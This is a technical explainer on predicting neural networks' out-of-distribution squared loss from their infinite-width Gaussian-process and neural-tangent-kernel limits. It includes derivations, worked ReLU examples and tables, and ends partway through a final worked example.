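# Predicting the Out-of-Distribution Loss of Neural Networks from Their Infinite-Width Gaussian-Process Limit

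## What is the infinite-width Gaussian-process limit of a neural network?

The out-of-distribution (OOD) loss of a neural network is its average error on data from a different source than its training data. Researchers usually train the network and then measure this loss, but the infinite-width limit lets them calculate it before training. A network with random weights computes a random function. As its layers grow wider, the distribution of that function approaches a Gaussian process (GP), a probability distribution over functions that is simple enough for a short formula to give the effect of training data on it. This GP is called the neural network Gaussian process (NNGP). Using it requires the architecture, the variances of the random weights and the training data, but no gradient descent.

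### Training and test distributions

In this section, a network takes an input x (a list of d numbers, such as the pixel values of an image) and returns one number f(x). It is trained on P inputs x₁, …, x_P with labels y₁, …, y_P. The training distribution is the probability distribution these inputs are drawn from, and the test distribution is the one the evaluation inputs are drawn from. A distribution shift is a difference between the two.

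In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the rule linking inputs to labels stays the same. For example, a network might learn to predict a city's electricity demand from the weather using only winter days, then have to predict demand on summer days. If many households buy air conditioners in the meantime, the rule changes too. This kind of shift is harder because the old labels are now misleading and the change can't be detected from the new inputs alone.

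The error measure throughout this subject is mostly squared loss, (f(x) − y)². The OOD loss is then its average over the test distribution:

OOD loss = E[(f(x) − y)²], with x from the test distribution.

Squared loss suits Gaussian processes because it corresponds to Gaussian noise on the labels, and a Gaussian process stays Gaussian after conditioning on labels with such noise. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, the posterior has no closed form. Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, therefore treated image classification as regression, with a target of 0.9 for the correct class and −0.1 for each of the nine others, so that the targets average to zero. They call this less principled than a proper classification model, but it lets researchers compare a Gaussian process and a trained network on the same task with the same loss.

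### Kernels and Gaussian processes

A kernel is a function K(x, x') of two inputs. Here it measures how strongly the outputs f(x) and f(x') of a random function f vary together. It must be symmetric, and for any inputs x₁, …, x_k and constants c₁, …, c_k, the sum of all the terms c_i c_j K(x_i, x_j) must not be negative, because that sum is the variance of c₁f(x₁) + … + c_k f(x_k).

A Gaussian process is a random function whose values at any finite list of inputs are jointly Gaussian. If its mean is zero everywhere, its kernel K determines it completely. Suppose K(x, x) = K(x', x') = 1 and K(x, x') = 0.755. Then f(x) and f(x') each have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.755. Given f(x) = 1, the expected value of f(x') is therefore 0.755. All the predictions discussed below are more elaborate versions of this inference.

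### One hidden layer

Consider a network with a single hidden layer of n units. Its width is n, and it computes

f(x) = b + v₁ φ(h₁(x)) + … + v_n φ(h_n(x)), where h_j(x) = c_j + w_j · x.

Here φ is the nonlinearity, for example the rectified linear unit (ReLU), φ(u) = max(0, u). The pre-activation h_j(x) is the input to the nonlinearity in hidden unit j. At initialisation, all parameters are independent Gaussian random numbers with mean zero. The biases b and c_j have variance s_b², the first-layer weights have variance s_w²/d, and the output weights v_j have variance s_w²/n.

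For fixed inputs, each hidden pre-activation is a weighted sum of Gaussian numbers, so it is exactly Gaussian at any width. Its covariance between two inputs is s_b² + s_w² (x · x')/d. After the nonlinearity, the values are no longer Gaussian (a ReLU unit, for example, returns exactly zero half of the time), so the output of a finite-width network is generally not Gaussian either. Wiederhold, Ayday and Ghoshdastidar (2026) stress in *Lifting Finite-Sample Gaussian Approximation of Wide Neural Networks to Functional Convergence* that the hidden pre-activations form a Gaussian process at every width, whereas the output becomes one only in the infinite-width limit.

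The output becomes Gaussian through the central limit theorem. Apart from its bias, f(x) is a sum of n terms v_j φ(h_j(x)). Each hidden unit has its own independent weights, so the terms are independent and identically distributed. Each has mean zero because v_j has mean zero and is independent of h_j. As n grows, the sum approaches a Gaussian, whatever the distribution of a single term, as long as each term has finite variance. For several inputs, the vector of outputs, such as (f(x), f(x')), is also a sum of n independent and identically distributed vectors, so the multivariate version of the theorem applies. The outputs at any finite list of inputs therefore become jointly Gaussian, which means the random function becomes a Gaussian process.

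The kernel comes from the same sum. In the product f(x) f(x'), the terms that pair two different hidden units average to zero. The n terms that pair a unit with itself remain, each with a factor s_w²/n, and together they give

K(x, x') = s_b² + s_w² E[φ(h(x)) φ(h(x'))].

The expectation averages over the random weights of one hidden unit, so the result is a fixed function of the two inputs.

This argument applies only to finite lists of inputs. Proving that the whole function converges, at all inputs together, needs more care. The finite version covers a training set together with a test set, and Matthews, Rowland and colleagues (2018) note in *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* that it is enough for most uses in machine learning.

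The output weights have variance s_w²/n, so a typical weight has size proportional to 1/√n. This scaling is necessary for the sum over hidden units to have finite, non-zero variance in the limit. If the weights kept variance s_w² at every width, the variance of the sum would grow in proportion to n, and going from 100 hidden units to 10,000 would make typical outputs ten times larger. If typical weights had size 1/n instead, the variance of the sum would shrink like 1/n, and in the limit every network would return only its bias. Most common initialisation schemes already scale weights by 1/√n.

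A network with several outputs, such as one per class, gives one Gaussian process per output. The outputs share all their hidden units, but in the limit they are independent because they are jointly Gaussian with zero covariance. In the NNGP, training labels for one output therefore carry no information about another.

### Deeper networks

For a deeper network one repeats the argument layer by layer. Write K⁰ for the kernel of the first pre-activations and Kˡ for the kernel after l hidden layers. Then

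K⁰(x, x') = s_b² + s_w² (x · x')/d,

Kˡ(x, x') = s_b² + s_w² E[φ(u) φ(u')],

where u and u' are jointly Gaussian with mean zero, variances Kˡ⁻¹(x, x) and Kˡ⁻¹(x', x'), and covariance Kˡ⁻¹(x, x'). A network with L hidden layers has the output kernel K^L. Only three numbers pass from one layer to the next for each pair of inputs, so a network with millions of weights per layer reduces to a two-dimensional integral per layer.

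Repeating the argument from layer to layer assumes that the incoming pre-activations are Gaussian and independent across units. At finite width, they are neither beyond the first layer. Lee and colleagues avoid the problem by taking the widths to infinity one at a time, starting with the layer nearest the input, so that each layer receives exactly Gaussian inputs from the previous one. Real networks are not widened one layer at a time, and Matthews and colleagues proved the result for layers that all widen together, even at very different rates. Their proof uses the fact that the hidden units of a layer, though dependent, are exchangeable, meaning that relabelling them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Central limit theorems also exist for exchangeable variables under conditions on their moments, which Matthews and colleagues check layer by layer.

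The proof also requires the nonlinearity φ to be continuous and to grow at most linearly, meaning |φ(u)| ≤ c + m|u| for some constants c and m. ReLU and sigmoid units satisfy this. Some such condition is necessary because a function can turn a Gaussian variable into a Cauchy variable, which has no mean, so the ordinary central limit theorem would not apply.

Lee and colleagues give a second derivation, which also clarifies what a finite-width network is. If the outputs of one layer's hidden units are held fixed, the next layer's pre-activations are sums of Gaussian weights with fixed coefficients, so they are exactly a Gaussian process. Its kernel depends only on the averages of φ(h_j(x)) φ(h_j(x')) over the units j. At finite width these averages vary from one random initialisation to the next, so a finite random network is a mixture of Gaussian processes with different kernels. These kernels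 scatter around a common value, and the scatter vanishes as the layers widen.

### The ReLU kernel

For ReLU units the integral has an exact solution. Let t be the angle between the two inputs as measured by the previous layer's kernel K:

cos t = K(x, x') / √(K(x, x) K(x', x')).

Then the next layer's kernel is

K_next(x, x') = s_b² + (s_w² / 2π) √(K(x, x) K(x', x')) (sin t + (π − t) cos t).

As a small example, take one hidden layer, weight variance s_w² = 2 and no biases, and scale the inputs so that K⁰(x, x) = 1. (With this weight variance, that means a squared length of d/2.) The formula reduces to K¹ = (sin t + (π − t) cos t)/π, where t is now the ordinary angle between the inputs. Three of its values follow without the formula:

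- At 0 degrees the two pre-activations u and u' are equal. Half of the time ReLU returns zero and otherwise it returns u, so E[φ(u)²] = 1/2. Multiplying by 2 gives 1.
- At 90 degrees u and u' are independent. The mean of max(0, u) is 1/√(2π), its square is 1/(2π), and multiplying by 2 gives 1/π, or 0.318.
- At 180 degrees u' = −u. One of the two units is always off, so the product is always zero.

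The table adds the value at 45 degrees and the result of applying the formula once more, for a network with two hidden layers.

| Angle between inputs | Input kernel K⁰ | One hidden layer | Two hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 45° | 0.707 | 0.755 | 0.792 |
| 90° | 0 | 0.318 | 0.494 |
| 180° | −1 | 0 | 0.318 |

ReLU removes half of the signal, and the weight variance of 2 compensates exactly for this, so the first row stays at 1. A smaller variance would make the signal shrink with depth, and a larger one would make it grow without bound.

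The other rows rise from left to right because each extra layer makes different inputs look more alike. Lee and colleagues show this effect for kernels of increasing depth. At infinite depth, the ReLU kernel gives every pair of inputs correlation 1, so it cannot distinguish between them. For tanh units, the outcome depends on the weight and bias variances. When the bias variance dominates, all inputs again become perfectly correlated. When the weight variance dominates, even similar inputs become less correlated with depth, until all distinct pairs have the same correlation, below 1. In both cases, a very deep kernel retains information about the inputs only in its small difference from the infinite-depth kernel, which eventually falls below the computer's numerical precision. Depth and the two variances are therefore modelling choices that matter in the NNGP, much as they do in a network.

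### Conditioning on training data

So far the Gaussian process describes an untrained network. Training data come in through conditioning: out of all the random functions, keep those that agree with the labels, exactly or up to noise. Suppose each label is the function's value plus independent Gaussian noise of variance λ. The P labels and the unknown value f(x) at some new input x are then jointly Gaussian, and the standard rule for conditioning one part of a Gaussian vector on another gives a Gaussian distribution for f(x), with

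posterior mean: μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K_train + λI)⁻¹ y,

posterior variance: v(x) = K(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K_train + λI)⁻¹ k(x).

Here K_train is the P × P matrix of kernel values between training inputs, k(x) is the list of kernel values between x and each training input, y is the list of labels and I is the identity matrix. The constant λ on the diagonal is the ridge. The posterior mean is the average prediction at x after conditioning, and the posterior variance is the remaining spread around that average.

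The numbers in the table are enough to work through an example with one hidden layer, a single training input with label 1, and no ridge. At an input 45 degrees away, the posterior mean is 0.755 and the posterior variance is 1 − 0.755² = 0.429. At 90 degrees, the mean falls to 0.318 and the variance rises to 0.899. At 180 degrees, the mean is 0 and the variance is 1, the same as before training, so the training example has no effect on the prediction in the opposite direction. With a ridge of 0.1, the fit is no longer exact, and the mean at the training input itself is 1/1.1 = 0.909.

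If we add a second training input at 90 degrees to the first and predict halfway between them, again without a ridge, the posterior mean is 0.573 times the sum of the two labels. If both labels are 1, the prediction is 1.146, and if they are 1 and −1, it is 0. The posterior variance is 0.134 in both cases. It depends on the inputs but not the labels, so we can compute it for new test inputs before they are labelled.

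These formulas are useful for studying distribution shift because they apply to any input x. The kernel is defined for every pair of inputs, including pairs that the training distribution would never produce. Predictions on inputs unlike the training data can still be wrong, since they depend more on the kernel, and hence on the architecture and the variances, than on data.

Most of the memory and computing time goes to the matrix K_train. Its size grows with the square of the number of training examples, and solving the linear system exactly takes time proportional to the cube of that number. Lee and colleagues ran the exact calculation on training sets of up to 50,000 images. For nonlinearities without a closed-form kernel, they rescale all inputs to the same length, compute the two-dimensional integral once over a grid of variances and correlations, and interpolate between the stored values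 at every layer. With this table, computing the kernel usually takes less time than solving the linear system.

Conditioning in this way amounts to exact Bayesian inference over all the weights of an infinitely wide network. Gradient descent is a different procedure, and when it trains all layers, its infinite-width limit involves another kernel, the neural tangent kernel (NTK). *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) uses the NNGP to describe randomly initialised networks and the NTK to describe training. All the formulas and numbers above are for the NNGP.

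### History and other architectures

Radford Neal derived the limit for networks with one hidden layer in 1994. He wanted to understand Bayesian neural networks, which require a prior distribution over weights even though individual weights have no intuitive meaning. The limit shows what such a prior implies about the functions the network computes. Neal also suggested that something similar might hold for deeper networks. In *Computing with Infinite Networks*, Williams (1996) found exact kernels for sigmoidal and Gaussian hidden units and remarked that computing with infinite networks may be easier than computing with finite ones.

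Extending the result to deep networks took another two decades. In 2009 Youngmin Cho and Lawrence Saul published the ReLU formula and a recursive kernel meant to imitate a multilayer network. According to Matthews and colleagues, the recursion was correct but its justification was flawed, because it applied a kernel's feature map to its own output, which need not have the right dimension. In 2015 Tamir Hazan and Tommi Jaakkola built kernels for networks with two hidden layers. The papers by Lee and colleagues and by Matthews and colleagues, which appeared at the same conference in 2018, established the limit for fully connected networks of any depth. Work on convolutional networks followed almost immediately, with the number of channels playing the role of width.

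The layer-by-layer derivation assumes that each layer's weights are random and independent of everything earlier. It therefore does not cover recurrent networks, which read a sequence one element at a time and apply the same weight matrix at every step. In *Tensor Programs I*, Yang (2019) defined a small formal language whose main operations are multiplication by a random matrix and application of a nonlinearity to each coordinate. He proved that, under mild conditions, any network expressible in this language has a Gaussian-process limit, even if it reuses its weights. The theorem also covers pooling, skip connections and the common forms of normalisation. In his example, a recurrent network reads two sentences, of seven and nine words, and returns a number after each word. In the infinite-width limit, all 16 numbers are jointly Gaussian, with a 16 × 16 kernel matrix. At width 1,000, the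 final outputs for the two sentences matched the predicted distribution. Agazzi, Mosig García and Trevisan (2026), in *Quantitative Gaussian-Process Limits of Tensor Programs*, added explicit bounds on the error at finite width for a somewhat narrower class of networks.

The Gaussian limit is harder to obtain for attention, the core operation of the Transformer networks behind current language models. An attention layer computes a similarity score for each pair of positions in a sequence, as the dot product of two vectors of length n, and uses the scores to weight the positions. Standard Transformers divide the dot product by √n, which leaves the scores random however wide the layer is and breaks the central-limit argument. Yang recovers a Gaussian limit by dividing by n instead, but this sends every score to zero, so the layer no longer measures similarity. Jiri Hron and colleagues, in *Infinite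 attention* (2020), also recover it, keeping the usual scaling and letting the number of attention heads (parallel copies of the operation) go to infinity, which averages out the randomness.

Actual Transformers typically have between 1 and 128 heads. In *Infinite-Width Limit of a Single Attention Layer*, Sakai, Karakida and Imaizumi (2025) derived the limit for a finite number of heads and the standard scaling. The output is Gaussian for fixed attention scores, but the scores are random, so the output is a mixture of Gaussians with different covariances rather than a Gaussian process. Their simulations at finite width agree with this. The formulas for the posterior mean and variance therefore apply to a standard Transformer only if it is modified to have rescaled scores or infinitely many heads.

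## Which kind of training does the limit describe?

The NNGP posterior comes from exact Bayesian inference in an infinitely wide network, but people usually train networks by gradient descent. Whether gradient descent gives the same predictions depends on which layers it trains and whether it includes noise. Training only the last layer leads to the NNGP posterior. Training all layers also leads to this posterior if gradient descent includes noise and weight decay and runs long enough. Plain gradient descent on all layers generally leads to a different Gaussian distribution, whose mean comes from the neural tangent kernel (NTK). All these results assume squared loss and a fixed number of training examples as the width goes to infinity.

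### Exact Bayesian inference

Bayesian inference starts from a prior distribution over the weights and scales the probability of each setting of the weights by how likely the labels are under it. This gives the NNGP posterior if the prior is the usual random initialisation and the labels have Gaussian noise of variance λ.

At a new input x, the output of a network drawn from this posterior has mean μ(x) and variance v(x). The variance therefore affects the loss of a single sampled network. Averaging the outputs of many sampled networks gives μ(x) with almost no variance. For a finite network, the exact average over all weights is intractable.

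### Training only the last layer

Suppose we draw all the weights at random, freeze the hidden layers and train only the output weights. The hidden units then supply fixed features, and training is ordinary linear regression on them. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, solve this case exactly. With learning rate η and very small steps, the output at time t is Gaussian over random initialisations, with

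mean: k(x)ᵀ K_train⁻¹ (I − exp(−ηt K_train)) y,

variance: K(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ K_train⁻¹ (I − exp(−2ηt K_train)) k(x).

At t = 0 this describes the untrained network, with mean zero and variance K(x, x). As t grows, the exponentials vanish, leaving the NNGP posterior with no ridge term. Each trained network is then a draw from that posterior. Its randomness comes from its initial weights, and training removes that randomness at the training inputs but only partly elsewhere.

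The kernel matrix K_train has to be invertible, and training has to converge. Stopping early gives a distribution between the prior and the posterior. In the earlier example with one ReLU hidden layer and one training input with label 1, the posterior at 45 degrees has mean 0.755 and variance 0.429. Stopping at ηt = 1 gives mean 0.478 and variance 0.507. The output weights must also start at random values, because if they start at zero, every network converges to the posterior mean.

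### Gradient descent with noise and weight decay

The NNGP can also describe a network with all its layers trained. Naveh, Ben David and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting the Outputs of Finite Deep Neural Networks Trained with Noisy Gradients*, study gradient descent on the full training set with two additions. Weight decay pulls every weight towards zero, and random noise perturbs every weight at each step:

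change in θ = −η(γθ + ∇L) + √(2ηT) ξ.

Here θ is the list of all weights, L is the total squared error on the training set, γ is the strength of the weight decay, and ξ is a list of independent standard Gaussian numbers. The temperature T sets the amount of noise. For small steps, these are the Langevin dynamics of statistical physics. After a long time they reach an equilibrium in which the probability of the weights θ is proportional to

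exp(−(γ|θ|²/2 + L)/T).

This is a Bayesian posterior. The weight-decay term corresponds to a Gaussian prior with variance T/γ, and the loss term corresponds to Gaussian label noise with variance T/2. In the infinite-width limit the outputs therefore follow the NNGP posterior with ridge T/2. (If L is half the total squared error, as in many papers, the ridge is T.)

Several conditions apply:

- The learning rate must be small enough for the steps to approximate continuous time.
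- The weight decay in each layer must grow in proportion to the width of the layer before it. Otherwise the prior variance T/γ would not shrink like 1/n.
- Training must reach equilibrium.
- The dynamics must be ergodic, which means that averaging one network's output over a long run gives the same result as averaging over the equilibrium distribution.

Ergodicity is hard to prove for a non-convex loss. Naveh and colleagues rely on weaker evidence, mainly that their formulas, once corrected for finite width, accurately predict the time-averaged outputs of real networks. They also need ergodicity only for the average output, and they find that outputs become uncorrelated with their earlier values much faster than weights do.

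Once a training run reaches equilibrium, the distribution of its weights no longer depends on their initial values. The weight variances in the kernel should therefore be the values T/γ set by noise and weight decay, which can differ from the variances at initialisation.

Ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is noisy too, because each step uses a random batch of training examples. But the size and direction of this noise depend on the current weights, and the noise is correlated over time, so the equilibrium formula does not apply. Naveh and colleagues argue that the difference should be small when the noise and learning rate are small. They also point out that moderate learning rates often improve performance, an effect their theory omits.

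### Plain gradient descent and the NTK

Without noise or weight decay, small steps on half the total squared error change the output at x at the rate

df(x)/dt = η Σᵢ Θ(x, xᵢ) (yᵢ − f(xᵢ)),

where the sum runs over the training examples and

Θ(x, x') = Σⱼ (∂f(x)/∂θⱼ) (∂f(x')/∂θⱼ)

is the tangent kernel, a sum over all trainable parameters. Unlike the NNGP kernel, which describes random networks before training, it measures how much a training step on one input moves the output at another.

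In a finite network, Θ depends on the random initial weights and changes during training. In 2018 Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler proved that at infinite width Θ becomes a fixed function of the two inputs, called the NTK, and stays constant during training. Golikov, Pokonechnyy and Korviakov (2022) explain why in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, using a network with one hidden layer of n units. They write each output weight as a trainable number of typical size 1 multiplied by a fixed factor 1/√n. During training, each of these numbers moves by only about 1/√n. Together, these movements change the output by a finite amount, but the kernel barely changes because it is an average over hidden units that have each barely changed. The network then behaves like its linear approximation around the initial weights. Huang and Deng note that a fixed kernel also rules out feature learning,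 in which training reshapes the network's internal representations to suit the data.

The NTK has a layer-by-layer formula similar to that of the NNGP. Starting from Θ⁰ = K⁰,

Θˡ(x, x') = Kˡ(x, x') + s_w² Θˡ⁻¹(x, x') E[φ'(u) φ'(u')],

where φ' is the derivative of the nonlinearity, and u and u' are the same Gaussian pair as in the formula for Kˡ. The first term comes from training the weights and biases that feed directly into the output, and the second from training the earlier layers. If only the last layer is trained, the second term disappears and the tangent kernel is the NNGP kernel, which is why that case leads to the NNGP posterior.

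To find the distribution of trained networks, let q(x) be the list of NTK values between x and each training input, let Θ_train be the NTK matrix on the training inputs, and let a(x) = Θ_train⁻¹ q(x). A network that starts as the random function f₀ ends at

f(x) = f₀(x) + a(x)ᵀ (y − f₀(train)),

where f₀(train) is the list of its initial outputs on the training inputs. The initial outputs are Gaussian with mean zero and kernel K, so over random initialisations the trained network has

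mean: a(x)ᵀ y,

variance: K(x, x) − 2a(x)ᵀ k(x) + a(x)ᵀ K_train a(x).

The variance depends on both kernels. K describes the randomness at initialization, and Θ, through a(x), describes how correcting the network's outputs at the training inputs changes its output at x.

For the earlier ReLU example, E[φ'(u) φ'(u')] is the probability that both pre-activations are positive, (π − t)/2π for an angle t. The NTK is therefore K¹ plus cos t (π − t)/π. With one training input and label 1, the two limits give these predictions:

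| Angle from training input | K | Θ | NNGP mean | NTK mean | NNGP variance | NTK variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 45° | 0.755 | 1.286 | 0.755 | 0.643 | 0.429 | 0.442 |
| 90° | 0.318 | 0.318 | 0.318 | 0.159 | 0.899 | 0.924 |
| 180° | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The NTK mean looks like the posterior mean of a Gaussian process with kernel Θ, but the NTK variance at 45 degrees is 0.442, while such a process would have a posterior variance of 1.173. Lee, Xiao and colleagues conclude that gradient descent on all layers does not sample from the posterior of any probabilistic model. A possible exception is when the two kernels are proportional, as in a network with no nonlinearity and no biases.

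In a test of the formulas, 100 networks with three hidden layers of width 8,192 were trained on 128 examples and evaluated at inputs on the line between two training points. The mean and variance of the outputs followed the NTK formulas throughout training. The NNGP posterior was similar but noticeably different.

Their proof requires the smallest eigenvalue of Θ_train to be positive and the learning rate to be below a threshold set by the eigenvalues. It also assumes that the nonlinearity has a smoothly varying derivative, which excludes ReLU, although their experiments with wide ReLU networks agree with the theory. Cross-entropy loss has no closed formula, so the equations have to be solved numerically.

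Even plain gradient descent on all layers can end at the NNGP mean. If the output layer starts at exactly zero, no gradient reaches the hidden layers at first, and at infinite width their training never affects the output. The result also depends on the learning rates. In the usual parametrisation, which has no fixed factors 1/√n, the learning rate must shrink like 1/n as the width n grows. Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues (2026), in *A Gaussian Process View on Observation Noise and Initialization*, show that if all layers share this rate, the contribution of the first layer's weights vanishes in proportion to d/n, where d is the number of inputs. For a network with one hidden layer and no biases, this leaves only the NNGP kernel. For small colour images with d = 3,072, however, the first layer still matters at a width of a few thousand. A prediction should therefore use an NTK computed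 with the actual network's learning rates.

### A theory that joins the two limits

Avidan, Li and Sompolinsky (2023), in *Connecting NTK and NNGP*, reconcile the noisy and noise-free cases by following noisy gradient descent over time. The two cases seem to conflict because a tiny amount of noise should hardly affect training. They take a small temperature T and make the weight decay γ proportional to T, which fixes the prior variance T/γ at σ². The initial weights have variance σ₀², which may differ from σ².

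Their main tool is the neural dynamical kernel D(t, t', x, x'), which compares the gradient of the output at x at time t with the gradient at x' at an earlier time t'. It averages over weights that move under noise and weight decay alone, and includes a factor exp(−T(t − t')/σ²) for the fading effect of old updates. The average output at time t is then

∫₀ᵗ D(t, t', x)ᵀ (y − f̄(t')) dt',

where D(t, t', x) lists the kernel values between x and the training inputs, and f̄(t') is the list of average outputs on the training inputs at time t'. The current prediction is thus a sum of all past training errors, weighted by how much each still affects x.

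When T is small, training has two phases. In the gradient-driven phase, noise and weight decay have not yet had a significant effect. D stays at its initial value, which is the NTK, and the average output converges exponentially to the NTK mean.

The diffusive phase takes a time of order 1/T. The training error is now close to zero, but many settings of the weights fit the data, and noise moves the network slowly among them. The remaining training errors are of order T, but they act for a time of order 1/T, so their total effect on test predictions is finite. The correlation with the initial function, which survives the first phase, decays to zero in this phase.

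The end point follows from the integral. Over long times, the integral of D approaches K/T, where K is the NNGP kernel for weight variance σ². A constant solution on the training inputs must therefore satisfy f̄ = (K_train/T)(y − f̄), which gives

f̄ = K_train (K_train + TI)⁻¹ y.

This is the NNGP posterior mean with ridge T. So the two limits describe the same training process at different times. If training stops soon after the network fits the data, the network is still near the NTK prediction.

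The second, diffusive phase can raise or lower accuracy. Avidan and colleagues solved their equations for a two-class task from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, using an S-shaped nonlinearity. Accuracy was 10% better at the end of the phase than at its start when σ₀ was small and σ was large, but 12% better at the start when σ₀ was large and σ was small. For ReLU, changing these variances does not affect the average predictions at the start or end of the phase, but the error can rise and fall between those points.

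Their theory also gives another form of the NTK variance. Without a ridge, and with K computed from the initial weights, it equals

v(x) + (a(x) − b(x))ᵀ K_train (a(x) − b(x)), where b(x) = K_train⁻¹ k(x).

The extra term cannot be negative, so the spread of gradient-trained networks is at least the NNGP posterior variance. This is because b(x) gives the best linear guess of f₀(x) from the initial outputs on the training inputs. Gradient descent uses a(x) instead, so it removes less of the initial randomness.

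### Label noise and prior means for the NTK

A network trained with plain gradient descent fits every label exactly, including any noise, and keeps part of its random initial function. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues address both problems.

For noisy labels, the training loss includes a penalty (β/2)|θ − θ₀|² on the distance of the weights θ from their initial values θ₀. In the infinite-width limit, this replaces Θ_train⁻¹ with (Θ_train + βI)⁻¹ in the formula for the trained network, so β acts as a ridge. Earlier researchers used this penalty but assumed without proof that the network stays close to its linear approximation. Older proofs relied on the training error going to zero, which does not happen with the penalty. The new proof instead shows that the gradient of the penalised loss decays exponentially, and it does not need the smallest eigenvalue of the NTK matrix to be positive.

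Ordinary weight decay does not have this effect, because it pulls the weights towards zero instead of towards their initial values. Without noise to keep the weights spread out, the output of an infinitely wide network eventually shrinks to zero everywhere.

To remove the random initial function, they train a shifted network,

f(x, θ) − f(x, θ₀) + m(x),

where m is any function chosen in advance. Training it with the penalty gives

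m(x) + q(x)ᵀ (Θ_train + βI)⁻¹ (y − m(train)),

which is the posterior mean of a Gaussian process with kernel Θ, prior mean m and label-noise variance β. In the limit, every initialisation gives the same answer, so one training run is enough. The price is storing a second copy of the weights and running the initial network for each prediction. The method does not provide the posterior variance.

On Kin8nm, a standard regression dataset about a robot arm, the method had a root-mean-square test error of 0.099, compared with 0.104 for an ensemble of five wide networks and 0.788 for one wide network without the penalty. An approximate Gaussian process with a standard Matérn kernel did better, at 0.075. The method differs from the single wide network in both the penalty and the starting function, so comparing them does not show how much each contributes.

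### Choosing the right prediction

When an NNGP prediction disagrees with an ordinary gradient-trained network, the cause may be the choice of kernel rather than an error in the infinite-width theory. Making the network wider will not remove the gap, because the network approaches the NTK prediction instead. The mismatch does not show up in training error either, because without a ridge both limits fit the training labels exactly.

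The resulting error in the predicted loss can have either sign. In the ReLU example, the expected squared error at 90 degrees for a true value of 1 is 1.363 under the NNGP and 1.631 under the NTK. If the true value is 0, the figures are 1.000 and 0.949. Averaging the outputs of many trained networks removes the variance but leaves the difference between the means.

The table lists the kernel, mean and variance for each training procedure. In the NTK rows, a(x) = (Θ_train + βI)⁻¹ q(x), with β = 0 when there is no penalty.

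| Training procedure | Kernel for the mean | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Bayesian inference with label noise λ | NNGP | k(x)ᵀ(K_train + λI)⁻¹y | K(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ(K_train + λI)⁻¹k(x) |
| Last layer only, to convergence | NNGP | k(x)ᵀK_train⁻¹y | K(x, x) − k(x)ᵀK_train⁻¹k(x) |
| All layers, with noise and weight decay, at equilibrium | NNGP, with weight variances T/γ | k(x)ᵀ(K_train + (T/2)I)⁻¹y | K(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ(K_train + (T/2)I)⁻¹k(x) |
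| All layers, plain gradient descent, to convergence | NTK | a(x)ᵀy | K(x, x) − 2a(x)ᵀk(x) + a(x)ᵀK_train a(x) |
| All layers, with penalty β on distance from the initial weights | NTK | a(x)ᵀy | K(x, x) − 2a(x)ᵀk(x) + a(x)ᵀK_train a(x) |
| Shifted network with prior mean m and penalty β | NTK | m(x) + a(x)ᵀ(y − m(train)) | 0 |

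## How is the loss on a shifted test set computed from a given training set?

At infinite width, every training procedure described so far gives a Gaussian distribution for the output at any input. For squared loss, the mean and variance of this distribution determine the expected loss at that input, and averaging over the test inputs gives the OOD loss. The training set stays fixed throughout. Averaging over training sets as well would give learning curves. Unless stated otherwise, the formulas and numbers below are for the NNGP.

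### One network and an ensemble

Let g(x) be the correct value at a test input x, and let f be a random network from the NNGP posterior. Its output is f(x) = μ(x) + δ, where δ has mean zero and variance v(x). Its squared error is therefore

(f(x) − g(x))² = (μ(x) − g(x))² + 2(μ(x) − g(x))δ + δ².

Across networks, the middle term averages to zero and δ² averages to v(x), which leaves

expected loss at x = (μ(x) − g(x))² + v(x).

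The first term is the squared error of the posterior mean, and the second comes from the scatter of individual networks around that mean. The OOD loss is the average of this sum over the test distribution. If the test labels are noisy, the loss also includes the variance of that noise.

The derivation uses only the mean and variance of f(x), so it also applies to networks trained by plain gradient descent, with the NTK mean and variance in place of μ and v. *Coding schemes in neural networks learning classification tasks* (2024) gives the same decomposition for the NNGP and notes that the variance term matters there but is negligible in the feature-learning networks it studies. *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (2026) applies the decomposition to Bayesian networks in the proportional regime, where width and number of training examples grow together. In this regime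 the kernel must be adjusted to the training data, but the adjustment disappears when the training set is small relative to the width.

Averaging the outputs of m independent networks divides the variance by m, so the expected loss of such an ensemble is (μ(x) − g(x))² + v(x)/m. The second term vanishes as m grows. Papers that report the test error of an infinite network usually give the error of the posterior mean, which is the loss of an infinite ensemble. This error omits v(x), so it is too low as a prediction for a single network. Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020) conclude in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* that single fully connected networks do worse than the corresponding kernels mainly because of this variance.

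### What a distribution shift changes

The posterior mean can be written as μ(x) = k(x)ᵀα, where α = (K_train + λI)⁻¹y depends only on the training set. The matrix in the posterior variance also depends only on the training set. A shift therefore affects the predicted loss only through

- the correct values g(x),
- the kernel value K(x, x) of each test input with itself, and
- the list k(x) of kernel values between the test input and the training inputs.

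A covariate shift can change all three. If only the labelling rule changes, the kernel values and the variance term stay the same.

Computing the variance v(x) requires no test labels. Because the squared error of the mean cannot be negative, the average of v(x) is a lower bound on the expected loss of a single network, whatever the labels are.

Going beyond this bound requires an assumption about g. The simplest is that g is a random function from the same Gaussian process and that λ is the true noise variance of the training labels. Given the training data, g(x) then has mean μ(x) and variance v(x), so the expected loss is v(x) for an infinite ensemble and 2v(x) for a single network. Real labelling rules may be much smoother or rougher than a random network, and these estimates can then be very inaccurate.

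Without a ridge, multiplying the kernel by a constant multiplies the posterior variance by that constant but leaves the posterior mean unchanged. In a network without biases, halving the typical size of the initial output weights therefore divides the variance term by four and does not change the loss of an infinite ensemble.

### A worked example

In this example, the inputs lie on a circle, the kernel is that of one hidden ReLU layer, as in the earlier examples, and the target is g = cos(angle). The two training points are at 0 degrees, with label 1, and at 90 degrees, with label 0. There is no label noise and no ridge.

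The kernel value between the two training points is 0.318. Solving the two linear equations gives α = (1.113, −0.354), so

μ(x) = 1.113 K(x, 0°) − 0.354 K(x, 90°).

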